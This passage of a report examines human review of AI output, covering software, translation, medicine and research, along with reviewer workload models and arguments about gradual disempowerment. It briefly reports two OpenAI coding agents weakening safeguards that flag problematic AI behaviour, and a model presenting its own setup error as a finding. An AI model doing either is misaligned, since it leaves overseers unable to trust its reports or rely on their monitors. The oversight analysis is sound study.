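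The state also needs a rule for restoring full review. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and normally find mistakes in 1% of them. They would have about a 5% chance of finding three or more mistakes in four weeks. If the error rate rose to 5%, that chance would be 77%, so three mistakes in four weeks would be a reasonable trigger for returning to approval in advance. A major update to the AI should also trigger this, because only the old version was tested on the first 500 patients.

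## People who check AI's work, 2023 to 2026

Utah's regulators decided in advance how many of an AI's prescriptions physicians would check. In software, translation and research, employers and checkers mostly decide between themselves how much to check. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many checkers have been writing less and spending more time judging AI's output.

### Software developers

At most software companies, a developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, and a colleague reads the change before it becomes part of the shared code. The colleague has formal authority over the change and can ask for corrections or reject it.

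*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how this review changed at one mid-sized company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none.

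Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and the pull requests had also become larger. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

The quality of the code did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. Perhaps the AI's code was good enough that silent approval did little harm, or the automated reviewers caught what people missed. But developers reverse a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, and a security hole can stay hidden for years. Because the number of changes doubled, a flat rate also means about twice as many reversals. He and colleagues consider the company close to an ideal case for AI because it paid for the tools without limits, so they treat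 its gain in output as an upper bound.

Reviewers of open-source AI research software also seem to be giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared the first quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. Regular contributors who showed signs of using AI typically submitted about three times as much code in the later quarter. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and 46% on the others. Multiplying the growth in code by the comment rate on AI-assisted changes gives 3.02 × 0.36 = 1.09, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, across three times as much code. This is only a rough guide, because a typical contributor's output is not the same as a project's total, and good code needs fewer comments.

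Other evidence suggests that developers still review most agent-written changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of these changes merged without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for changes written by people. The median agent-written change took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. In projects that skipped some reviews, developers skipped them much more often for tests than for bug fixes, which suggests that they were saving their attention for riskier changes.

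However, a recorded review is weak evidence that a person assessed the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. When people took part, they often gave the agent further instructions instead of assessing the code themselves. The two studies disagree about how many changes get a review, perhaps because they cover different projects and months.

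Project maintainers still reject some machine-written code. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined changes reviewed by GitHub's Copilot. At any given time, those written by bots were 21.5% less likely to be merged than changes Copilot had not reviewed, while those written by people were 4.2% more likely. Some of the bots' changes may have been waiting for a maintainer with time to read them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that 26% considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem and another 35% considered them a minor issue.

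### Translators

Translators began correcting machine drafts, a task they call post-editing, well before ChatGPT. *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010) timed 12 translators working on software manuals and found that they translated 74% more words in the same time when correcting a machine's draft than when starting from scratch.

Whether post-editing machine translation raises translators' hourly earnings depends on the rate. Clients usually pay by the word, and pay less per word for post-editing. A translator who works 1.74 times as fast earns the same per hour if the rate falls to 57% of the old one (1/1.74). At 60% of the old rate the translator earns 4% more per hour, and at 50% earns 13% less. The translator also needs 74% more text to fill the same working week.

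In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of the translators who replied said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American local labour markets and found that translator employment grew more slowly where the use of Google Translate rose faster. It estimates that the United States added about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it would have otherwise.

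The volume of translated text has almost certainly grown, since a website can now translate every customer review for almost nothing. But nobody pays a translator to check most of that text. This is the exception to the elasticity formula, where demand rises sharply but the extra output needs no human labour.

Post-editors can change any word, but the machine draft still influences what they write. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) found that post-edited translations were simpler and kept closer to the original's wording than translations from scratch. In experiments with literary texts, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral found that translators produced more creative solutions without a machine draft. A post-editor could delete a dull sentence and start again, but a rate set for quick corrections does not pay for the time. In 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial of AI translation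 for some commercial fiction, with one round of human editing.

Both sets of experiments used older translation software. Current language models write more natural drafts, which should need fewer corrections. Their remaining errors may be harder to find, however, because a fluent mistranslation looks much like a correct translation.

### Researchers who delegate to agents

AI companies have begun to measure how far their own researchers are moving from doing work to checking it. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) finish a delegated task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates, sorted by how long the task would take a person.

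| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March | Finished unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones.

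At these rates, checking is clearly worthwhile. In Aghion and Tirole's model, reviewers stop studying proposals when the proposals are nearly always good, but these agents fail more than half the time. The amount of work to check may be a bigger problem. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour an agent ran. Running time is a poor measure of how much an agent produces, but researchers interviewed for the report did complain of "AI slop".

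People at OpenAI still make the larger decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes them as setting research priorities, judging which results to pursue and deciding whether to deploy a system. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. This oversight differs from approving a finished product because the researcher corrects the work while it is under way and learns how it is going.

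Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Rundown AI describes one example in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had the final say, but would have had to investigate the fault separately to check Claude's account of it.

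EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A reviewer who relies on an automated alarm therefore needs to know which people and AI agents can edit it.

### Work that still needs correcting

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

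Such work can be hard to check. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and finding the mistake meant looking at how the experiment had been set up.

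In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. The models also ranked their own output above better human work. That is a reason for caution about automated code review, where one AI system often judges another's work. However, a bias towards their own charts or research plans may not carry over to code.

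The gap is closing for some tasks. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. People who check AI's work can expect the easiest checks to disappear first. By Autor and Thompson's account, the remaining work would then be harder and better paid, but fewer people would do it.

### Whether doctors lose skill

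Reviewers need the skill to recognise mistakes, and Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people lose skills they stop using. Some of the first direct evidence on whether using AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. A common measure of skill is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

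Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and its plausible range is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

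The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so a change in the kinds of patients who had unassisted procedures, or an ordinary seasonal change, could explain part of the result. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Relying on the marks might instead have changed the doctors' habits, such as how carefully they searched, and they might recover those habits quickly.

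A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

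| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment for other factors, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a growth fell by 7%, with a range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both. The Norwegian trial makes a fall as large as 31% look unlikely, though it measured a different kind of growth and had no comparison group either.

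After Pedersen and colleagues removed the AI and allowed for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were back roughly where they had started. The team had expected the improvement to last. The software had helped these doctors find more growths but had not trained them to find more on their own. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase, so this result is less certain than the one for experienced doctors.

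Both studies are also a fairly mild test of deskilling, because the doctors still guided the camera and searched the bowel themselves every working day. A developer who approves AI-written code and no longer writes any gets much less practice.

### Advice that comes with reasons

Developers, lawyers and researchers increasingly receive an AI's answer with a written explanation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people judge the answer. They asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition. One group worked without AI, a second saw the AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third also saw its reasons.

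On the more subjective criteria, such as the quality of an idea, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. A later version of the paper compared the evaluators' choices with detailed expert assessments. Evaluators with AI chose better than those without it, but the explanations did not improve their choices further.

Early-stage proposals have no certain right answer, so the experiment measures agreement better than error. The evaluators were also screening quickly, and an explanation may be more useful to someone who has time to check it against the evidence. But many reviewers also screen quickly, including those who approve twice as many pull requests as before, and they can end up accepting a fluent explanation instead of checking the work.

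### Fewer junior jobs

Several studies suggest that employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. This comparison allowed for changes affecting a whole firm, such as a fall in sales. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

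*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) found a similar pattern across 285,000 American firms. After a firm adopted generative AI, its junior employment fell relative to other firms, mainly because it hired fewer people. But firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, including in the hiring they had already planned.

According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs overall than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report traces the gap to people employers never hired, and names AI as a possible cause. The estimate assumes that the earlier trend was sustainable. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022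 and 2023, just after technology companies had hired heavily.

Other researchers have found little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear sign that AI was changing the mix of American occupations unusually fast.

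These results may be compatible. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their number reduces the total by only about 1%. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's. Both reassuring studies cover a period before companies could give agents several hours of work at a time, so they are weak evidence about hiring in late 2026. There is fairly good evidence that young people in exposed occupations are having more trouble getting hired, but how much of this is due to AI remains uncertain.

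### Where future reviewers would come from

Junior staff have usually learned to judge work by doing it. New lawyers reviewed documents and new developers fixed small bugs, while senior colleagues corrected their work. AI can now do much of this work, so a firm can save money by hiring fewer beginners and asking its experienced staff to check the AI's output.

The harm from that choice takes years to appear. Suppose a firm has 100 senior reviewers who each stay for 20 years, so five leave every year. Recruits need eight years to reach that level and half of them get there, so the firm has to hire ten juniors a year. If it cuts its intake to five, the number of seniors stays at 100 for eight years, because people already in training keep reaching senior level. After that, only 2.5 replace every five who leave. The firm has 75 seniors 18 years after the cut and 50 after 28 years.

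The firm could hire experienced people from elsewhere, but that fails if its competitors have made the same cut. Each firm also has a reason to let others do the training, since a junior it has trained for eight years can leave for a competitor. He et al. cite research which found that the ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code remains concentrated among experienced developers.

Two things could ease the shortage. AI may improve so quickly that firms need far fewer reviewers by the 2040s, which would make the smaller intake about right. Firms could also have beginners attempt a task before they see the AI's version, as Wu suggested for radiologists. The Norwegian result suggests that working with the AI switched on may not be enough training for them.

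### Counting the new oversight jobs

Employers say they expect more work in overseeing AI, but their expectations are weaker evidence than job vacancies. The German tax advisers also expected more of this work, yet did not change their job postings. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which surveyed more than 1,000 employers, forecast 170 million new jobs worldwide by 2030. Its list of the fastest-growing occupations includes AI specialists, who mostly build and run systems, but has no category for people who check the systems' decisions.

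Hiring data show new AI jobs, but few that clearly consist of oversight. In January 2026 LinkedIn counted about 1.3 million new AI-related jobs worldwide, including AI engineers and data annotators. Many annotators judge AI output, but their ratings help train a model, and they cannot stop a decision about a particular patient or borrower. Lichtinger and Hosseini identified firms that had adopted generative AI by looking for job adverts for people to integrate it. Only about 4% of firms had posted one, and these jobs involved installing AI rather than supervising it.

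American occupational statistics have no separate code for AI oversight, so they would not show whether employers were creating such jobs. They also would not show checking that people do as part of an existing job, which seems to be more common. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers took on the extra review alongside their other work.

OpenAI is a partial exception. EconoTimes reports that the company's measure of its work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any other research area it tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved from other work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The measure covers research into making AI safe as well as direct supervision, and few other employers have as much reason to expand either kind of work.

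A survey asked 101 of the same company's researchers how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up to keep the most advanced agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If a team did this and its agents ran for as many hours as before, the time available to check each hour of the agents' work would fall from ten and a half minutes to about six.

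## Which features went with lasting authority, and whether they carry over to AI

Comparing nine of the groups that worked beside machines suggests which working conditions helped people keep control of decisions. It is less clear whether people who oversee AI will have those conditions, or whether employers will still want human reviewers once AI can review too.

### Nine groups compared

In the table, "yes" means that a condition should help the person keep control. A required signature includes any rule that a qualified person must make or approve the decision. People count as free to disagree if rejecting the machine's output causes little extra work and no trouble with a manager. The benefit clerks are the Polish job-centre staff, and the insurers' doctors are the ones who, according to former employees, signed Cigna's denials in batches. The scores are judgements about usual practice,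 not measurements.

| Group | Signature required | Personally liable | Sees the evidence | Enough time | Practises unaided | Free to disagree | Profession shapes standards | Demand growing | Real authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Kept |
| Supervising lawyers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
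| Radiologists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Smear readers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly kept |
| Loan officers | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Unclear | Mostly lost |
| Bank tellers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No longer | Never had much |
| Document reviewers | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Never had much |
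| Benefit clerks | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unclear | Lost |
| Insurers' doctors | Yes | Partly | No | No | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Lost (disputed) |

The most informative comparisons are between people with the same qualification, and they show that a licence alone cannot explain who kept control. Radiologists and insurers' doctors are both licensed physicians whose approval the rules often require, but radiologists look at the images, while the insurers' doctors reportedly signed without opening the files. Supervising lawyers and contract reviewers both have law licences, but only the supervising lawyers can change how the review works.

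### A counterexample for each condition

A required signature keeps a person in the process but does not make them decide anything. Courts required sworn affidavits for foreclosures, and many states required doctors to review insurers' denials, but people signed the affidavits and denials in bulk.

Personal liability fits the table better, since all three groups that kept their authority can face penalties for a bad decision. But lawyers who could have read about their colleagues' fines still cited invented cases without checking them, and mortgage employees signed their affidavits under oath. A penalty has little effect on signers who do not expect to be caught or do not realise there is anything to check.

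Access to the evidence is not enough either. Job-centre clerks met the unemployed people they were profiling and still changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. Evidence may help more if the person forms a view before seeing the machine's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining separate human and AI judgements gave more accurate results than using the AI as an adviser. However, if a formula combines the judgements, the person no longer makes the final decision and so has less authority.

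The evidence on time is stronger. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. The research follows the same examiners as their hours change, so it is better evidence than a comparison between fast and slow workers. But more time does not help someone who has no decision to make, such as a loan officer whose bank relies on the score alone.

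Contract reviewers read documents all day, so practice did not bring them authority. It still matters for the ability to notice mistakes, and it may become harder to get as AI improves. In the simplest model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn from cases in which the AI fails and lose skill in cases they leave to it. To keep their skill steady, they must work through at least this share of cases themselves:

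γ / (φ × π + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast they lose skill. If φ is twice γ, the share is 71% when the AI fails in 20% of cases and 91% when it fails in 5%. The paper concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from AI. That figure depends on people learning much less from the cases AI gets right. It also looks too high beside the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which found no clear loss of skill among experienced doctors.

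The link between freedom to disagree and lasting authority has counterexamples in both directions. Allegheny County's call screeners sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the risk score, yet they departed from it in about a third of cases. The British film readers were free to ignore the mammogram software, but they still missed more cancers when it had marked nothing.

Professional control of standards is neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting authority. Norwegian machinists had no licensed profession, but their union won them the right to edit programs. Doctors largely set medical standards, but Cigna decided which treatments to put on its list.

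Growing demand has the weakest connection with authority. It created jobs for weavers even though their looms did the weaving, and it can leave a reviewer less time for each case.

### What protects the job and what protects the decision

Signature rules and growing demand mainly protect jobs. At the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, they have accompanied a 55% increase in radiologists since Hinton's 2016 prediction, according to Prospect. The increase does not show how much time radiologists have for each scan or how often they overrule a model.

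Time, evidence, practice and freedom to disagree protect the decision, but they cost the employer money. An employer who needs a signature has a reason to get it as cheaply as possible, as Cigna's batches show. A law that protects only the signature can therefore preserve the job while the employer removes most of the work it involved.

Liability can give an employer a reason to keep a responsible person and give that person a reason to check. It can also leave someone with the blame for a decision they had no time to make.

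### One reviewer and 1,000 outputs a day

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, 10 of them wrong, and one person reviews all 1,000. Working eight hours without breaks, the reviewer has 28.8 seconds for each.

As in the calculation of override rates, m is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors corrected and d the share of right outputs wrongly changed. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give the final accuracy as 1 − m(1 − c), which assumes that the reviewer never spoils a right output. Without that assumption, the share still wrong after review is

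m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × d.

Experiments on visual search give some idea of c. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people looking for rare targets miss up to 30% of them in radiology, 40% or more in laboratory tests of untrained people, and up to 95% in baggage screening. The table uses these miss rates and assumes that the reviewer spoils 0.5% of correct outputs.

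| Errors caught | Errors missed | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 60% | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 |

Without a reviewer, ten would be wrong, so even the best of these reviewers removes only two errors a day, and the worst adds four or five. These rates are only a rough guide, because searching an image differs from checking a contract or a claim.

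To calculate how workload affects error detection, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory. The chance of finding an error within V seconds is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Setting κ to 24 seconds gives a 70% detection rate at 28.8 seconds.

| Outputs a day | Seconds for each | Errors caught | Wrong without review | Wrong after review |
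|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 57.6 | 91% | 5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 70% | 10 | 8.0 |
| 2,000 | 14.4 | 45% | 20 | 20.9 |
| 4,000 | 7.2 | 26% | 40 | 49.4 |

The reviewer stops improving the results at about 1,750 outputs a day, or 16 seconds each. In practice, a hurried reviewer might change fewer correct outputs, which would raise the daily number.

A better AI can have the same effect. The next table keeps the workload at 1,000 and the detection rate at 70%.

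| Outputs the AI gets wrong | Wrong without review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 19.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 8.0 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.3 |

This reviewer does more harm than good when the AI's error rate is below about 0.7%. That threshold depends heavily on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly changed output, review remains worthwhile until the AI's error rate falls to about 0.07%. A reviewer could also send doubtful cases to a colleague instead of changing them, which should spoil fewer correct outputs.

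The table probably overrates the reviewer of a very accurate AI, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read only these 100 cases, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%. In an artificial baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when targets fell from 50% of cases to 1%.

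The errors that remain can also be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that even untrained people caught many false matches made by commercial face recognition programs. Stricter settings left fewer false matches, but reviewers had more trouble catching the ones that remained.

Paying for accuracy does not easily solve this. Yin and colleagues show that if an employer pays only for correct results, the pay needed to keep a reviewer working rises without limit as AI improves. In a simple version of their model, effort e catches a share e of errors and costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars. A reviewer who earns R dollars for each correct output chooses e = m × R, where m is the AI's error rate. Getting the reviewer to catch 70% of errors requires paying $70 for each correct output when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and $700 when it is wrong 0.1% of the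 time.

Their alternative is to plant errors and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a $14 bonus produces the same effort. The average cost is 49 cents an output, regardless of the AI's accuracy. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

The case for planted errors also assumes that reviewers miss errors because they are not trying. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as hard to change, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no more effective than having two people read each mammogram. In another set of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Planted errors are therefore more dependable for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

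An employer also has to decide when to stop checking. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with if nobody catches it. Checking then takes more time than it saves when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the employer would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. A model's score on a general benchmark is no substitute, because the audit has to cover the kind of work the employer wants to stop checking.

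### How much nine cases can show

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of eight conditions, especially because several of the conditions usually occur together. Licensed professions, for example, tend to have signature rules, liability and some control over standards.

Two conditions, liability and freedom to disagree, get a full "yes" for exactly the three groups that kept their authority. This is weaker evidence than it looks. A condition that held for three of the nine groups but had nothing to do with authority would match those three by chance once in 84 times. With eight such conditions, the chance of at least one match is about 9%. The calculation also assumes that whoever scored the groups didn't know what happened to them. Anyone who has read that insurers' doctors signed in 1.2 seconds will readily conclude that they were not free to disagree.

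Most of the cases are famous because of a disaster, a lawsuit or a failed forecast. An office where clerks correct a program's mistakes rarely makes the news, so the table may exaggerate how often oversight fails. It also leaves out failures that nobody discovered.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Even if the table identifies the right conditions, AI may differ from earlier machines. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect considerable continuity. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory work shifted from manual labour towards running machines.

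They prefer audits, monitoring that calls for a person when something unusual happens, limits on what the AI can access, and reversible actions, rather than expecting people to approve every action. Approving every action would remove most of the benefit of automation, so either the approver would start approving without checking or the company would lose to a less careful competitor. The supervising lawyer's sample is already an audit of this kind. By the reviewer calculation, it makes sense to spend several minutes on each of 100 outputs instead of seconds on each of the full 1,000, provided someone can act on the errors found.

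Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to cause most of this change, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than more aggressive rivals. This argument fails in the insurance cases because, while a crash costs a car company money, an insurer can save money by wrongly denying a claim if the patient doesn't appeal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation has to fill such gaps.

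In a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan updated the argument. He divided software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and taking responsibility for delivering it. AI is shrinking the writing, which he put at perhaps a third of the work, while the other two parts may be growing. His team also found that the capability of leading AI agents rose sharply over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is much easier to supervise if it always fails on the same 30% than if it fails unpredictably.

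His historical evidence is less persuasive. He said that cash machines led to more teller jobs, but the branch figures do not support this well. He also cited stable employment among translators, although machine translation seems to have slowed job growth in that field in the United States. In any case, job numbers are weak evidence of who makes the decisions.

Narayanan limited his forecast to a world without a sudden jump in AI progress, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He also argued that AI was still far behind people in creativity. By November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) was reporting major AI breakthroughs in mathematics. Narayanan could answer that mathematics is easier to check than most work, but the breakthroughs make it riskier to rely on people keeping creative work.

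*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with factories. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved into mental work. If machines can do that too, the comparison doesn't show what work people would move to next.

### "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly, because institutions need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Companies need staff, whose wages pay for much of what companies sell. If AI can do the work, people lose this less visible influence even if they keep their votes.

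A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't depend on taxing them. Other governments could end up in a similar position if AI companies paid most of the taxes.

Competition would drive the change, because companies that kept strict human oversight would be slower and more expensive than those that gave AI more control. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make people less useful even before AI took over. Politicians might still pass laws while relying on AI to propose and write them and to explain existing law. A whole government could then keep its formal role but lose real control, in the same way as a single reviewer.

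Earlier cases support part of this argument. Machinists kept some control because production depended on their corrections, and lift operators lost control once lifts could run without them. But airlines still have two pilots in the cockpit because the law applies to every competitor, so no airline can gain an advantage by removing one. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies can use their wealth to change such laws. The attempts to allow single-pilot flight are a useful test of that claim, and so far the European regulator has not agreed to the change.

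*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence assume uninterrupted AI progress. This assumption is a weakness, because people who are losing their income can still vote, strike or demand restrictions, and might slow the technology down. But resistance has to come early enough to matter, and a gradual loss gives people no obvious moment to act. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss.

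In both forecasts, a person cannot approve everything a fast AI system does. The forecasts differ on whether people will remain useful enough for companies and governments to keep them in control by other means.

### AI as the reviewer

The answer depends partly on whether AI can take over the checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge individual comments from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. The top-rated human reviewers' comments were correct 92.3% of the time, 6 to 10 percentage points more often than those of three AI reviewers. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewers on the share of comments that were at once correct, highly significant and well supported, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

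People may also add little when the AI is better than they are. In the 106 experiments that Margondai and colleagues describe, when the person was better than the AI, the two together beat either one alone by about half a standard deviation. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by a similar amount. In a separate study of diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%.

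AI can also make human reviewers more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for court rulings against absent defendants met the legal requirements. An AI assistant that cited the relevant documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. This kind of assistance suits tasks with a list of requirements and documents to check them against, but may not work as well for less definite judgments.

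Replacing a human reviewer with an AI does not remove the problem of excessive trust, because an AI reviewer can also check too little. Lijo had an AI check AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafting AI made a tenth of its actual number of errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate.

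Naito objects that an AI checker would itself need checking, so a person who relies on an unverified one is approving work that nobody has reviewed. That is true, but people can audit a checker by sampling its decisions. Hiring more reviewers is a weaker solution. If the work to review grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers absorbs only 2.6 years of growth. This limit applies where anyone can submit work, as in patent applications or academic publishing, while a hospital has more control over how many scans its staff must read.

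Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the peer reviews for a major machine learning conference in 2026 were written entirely by AI. Narayanan called automated peer review a trap, because researchers who let AI judge their work would give up control over which research succeeds. Better AI reviews would not answer that objection, because it concerns who sets the direction of a field.

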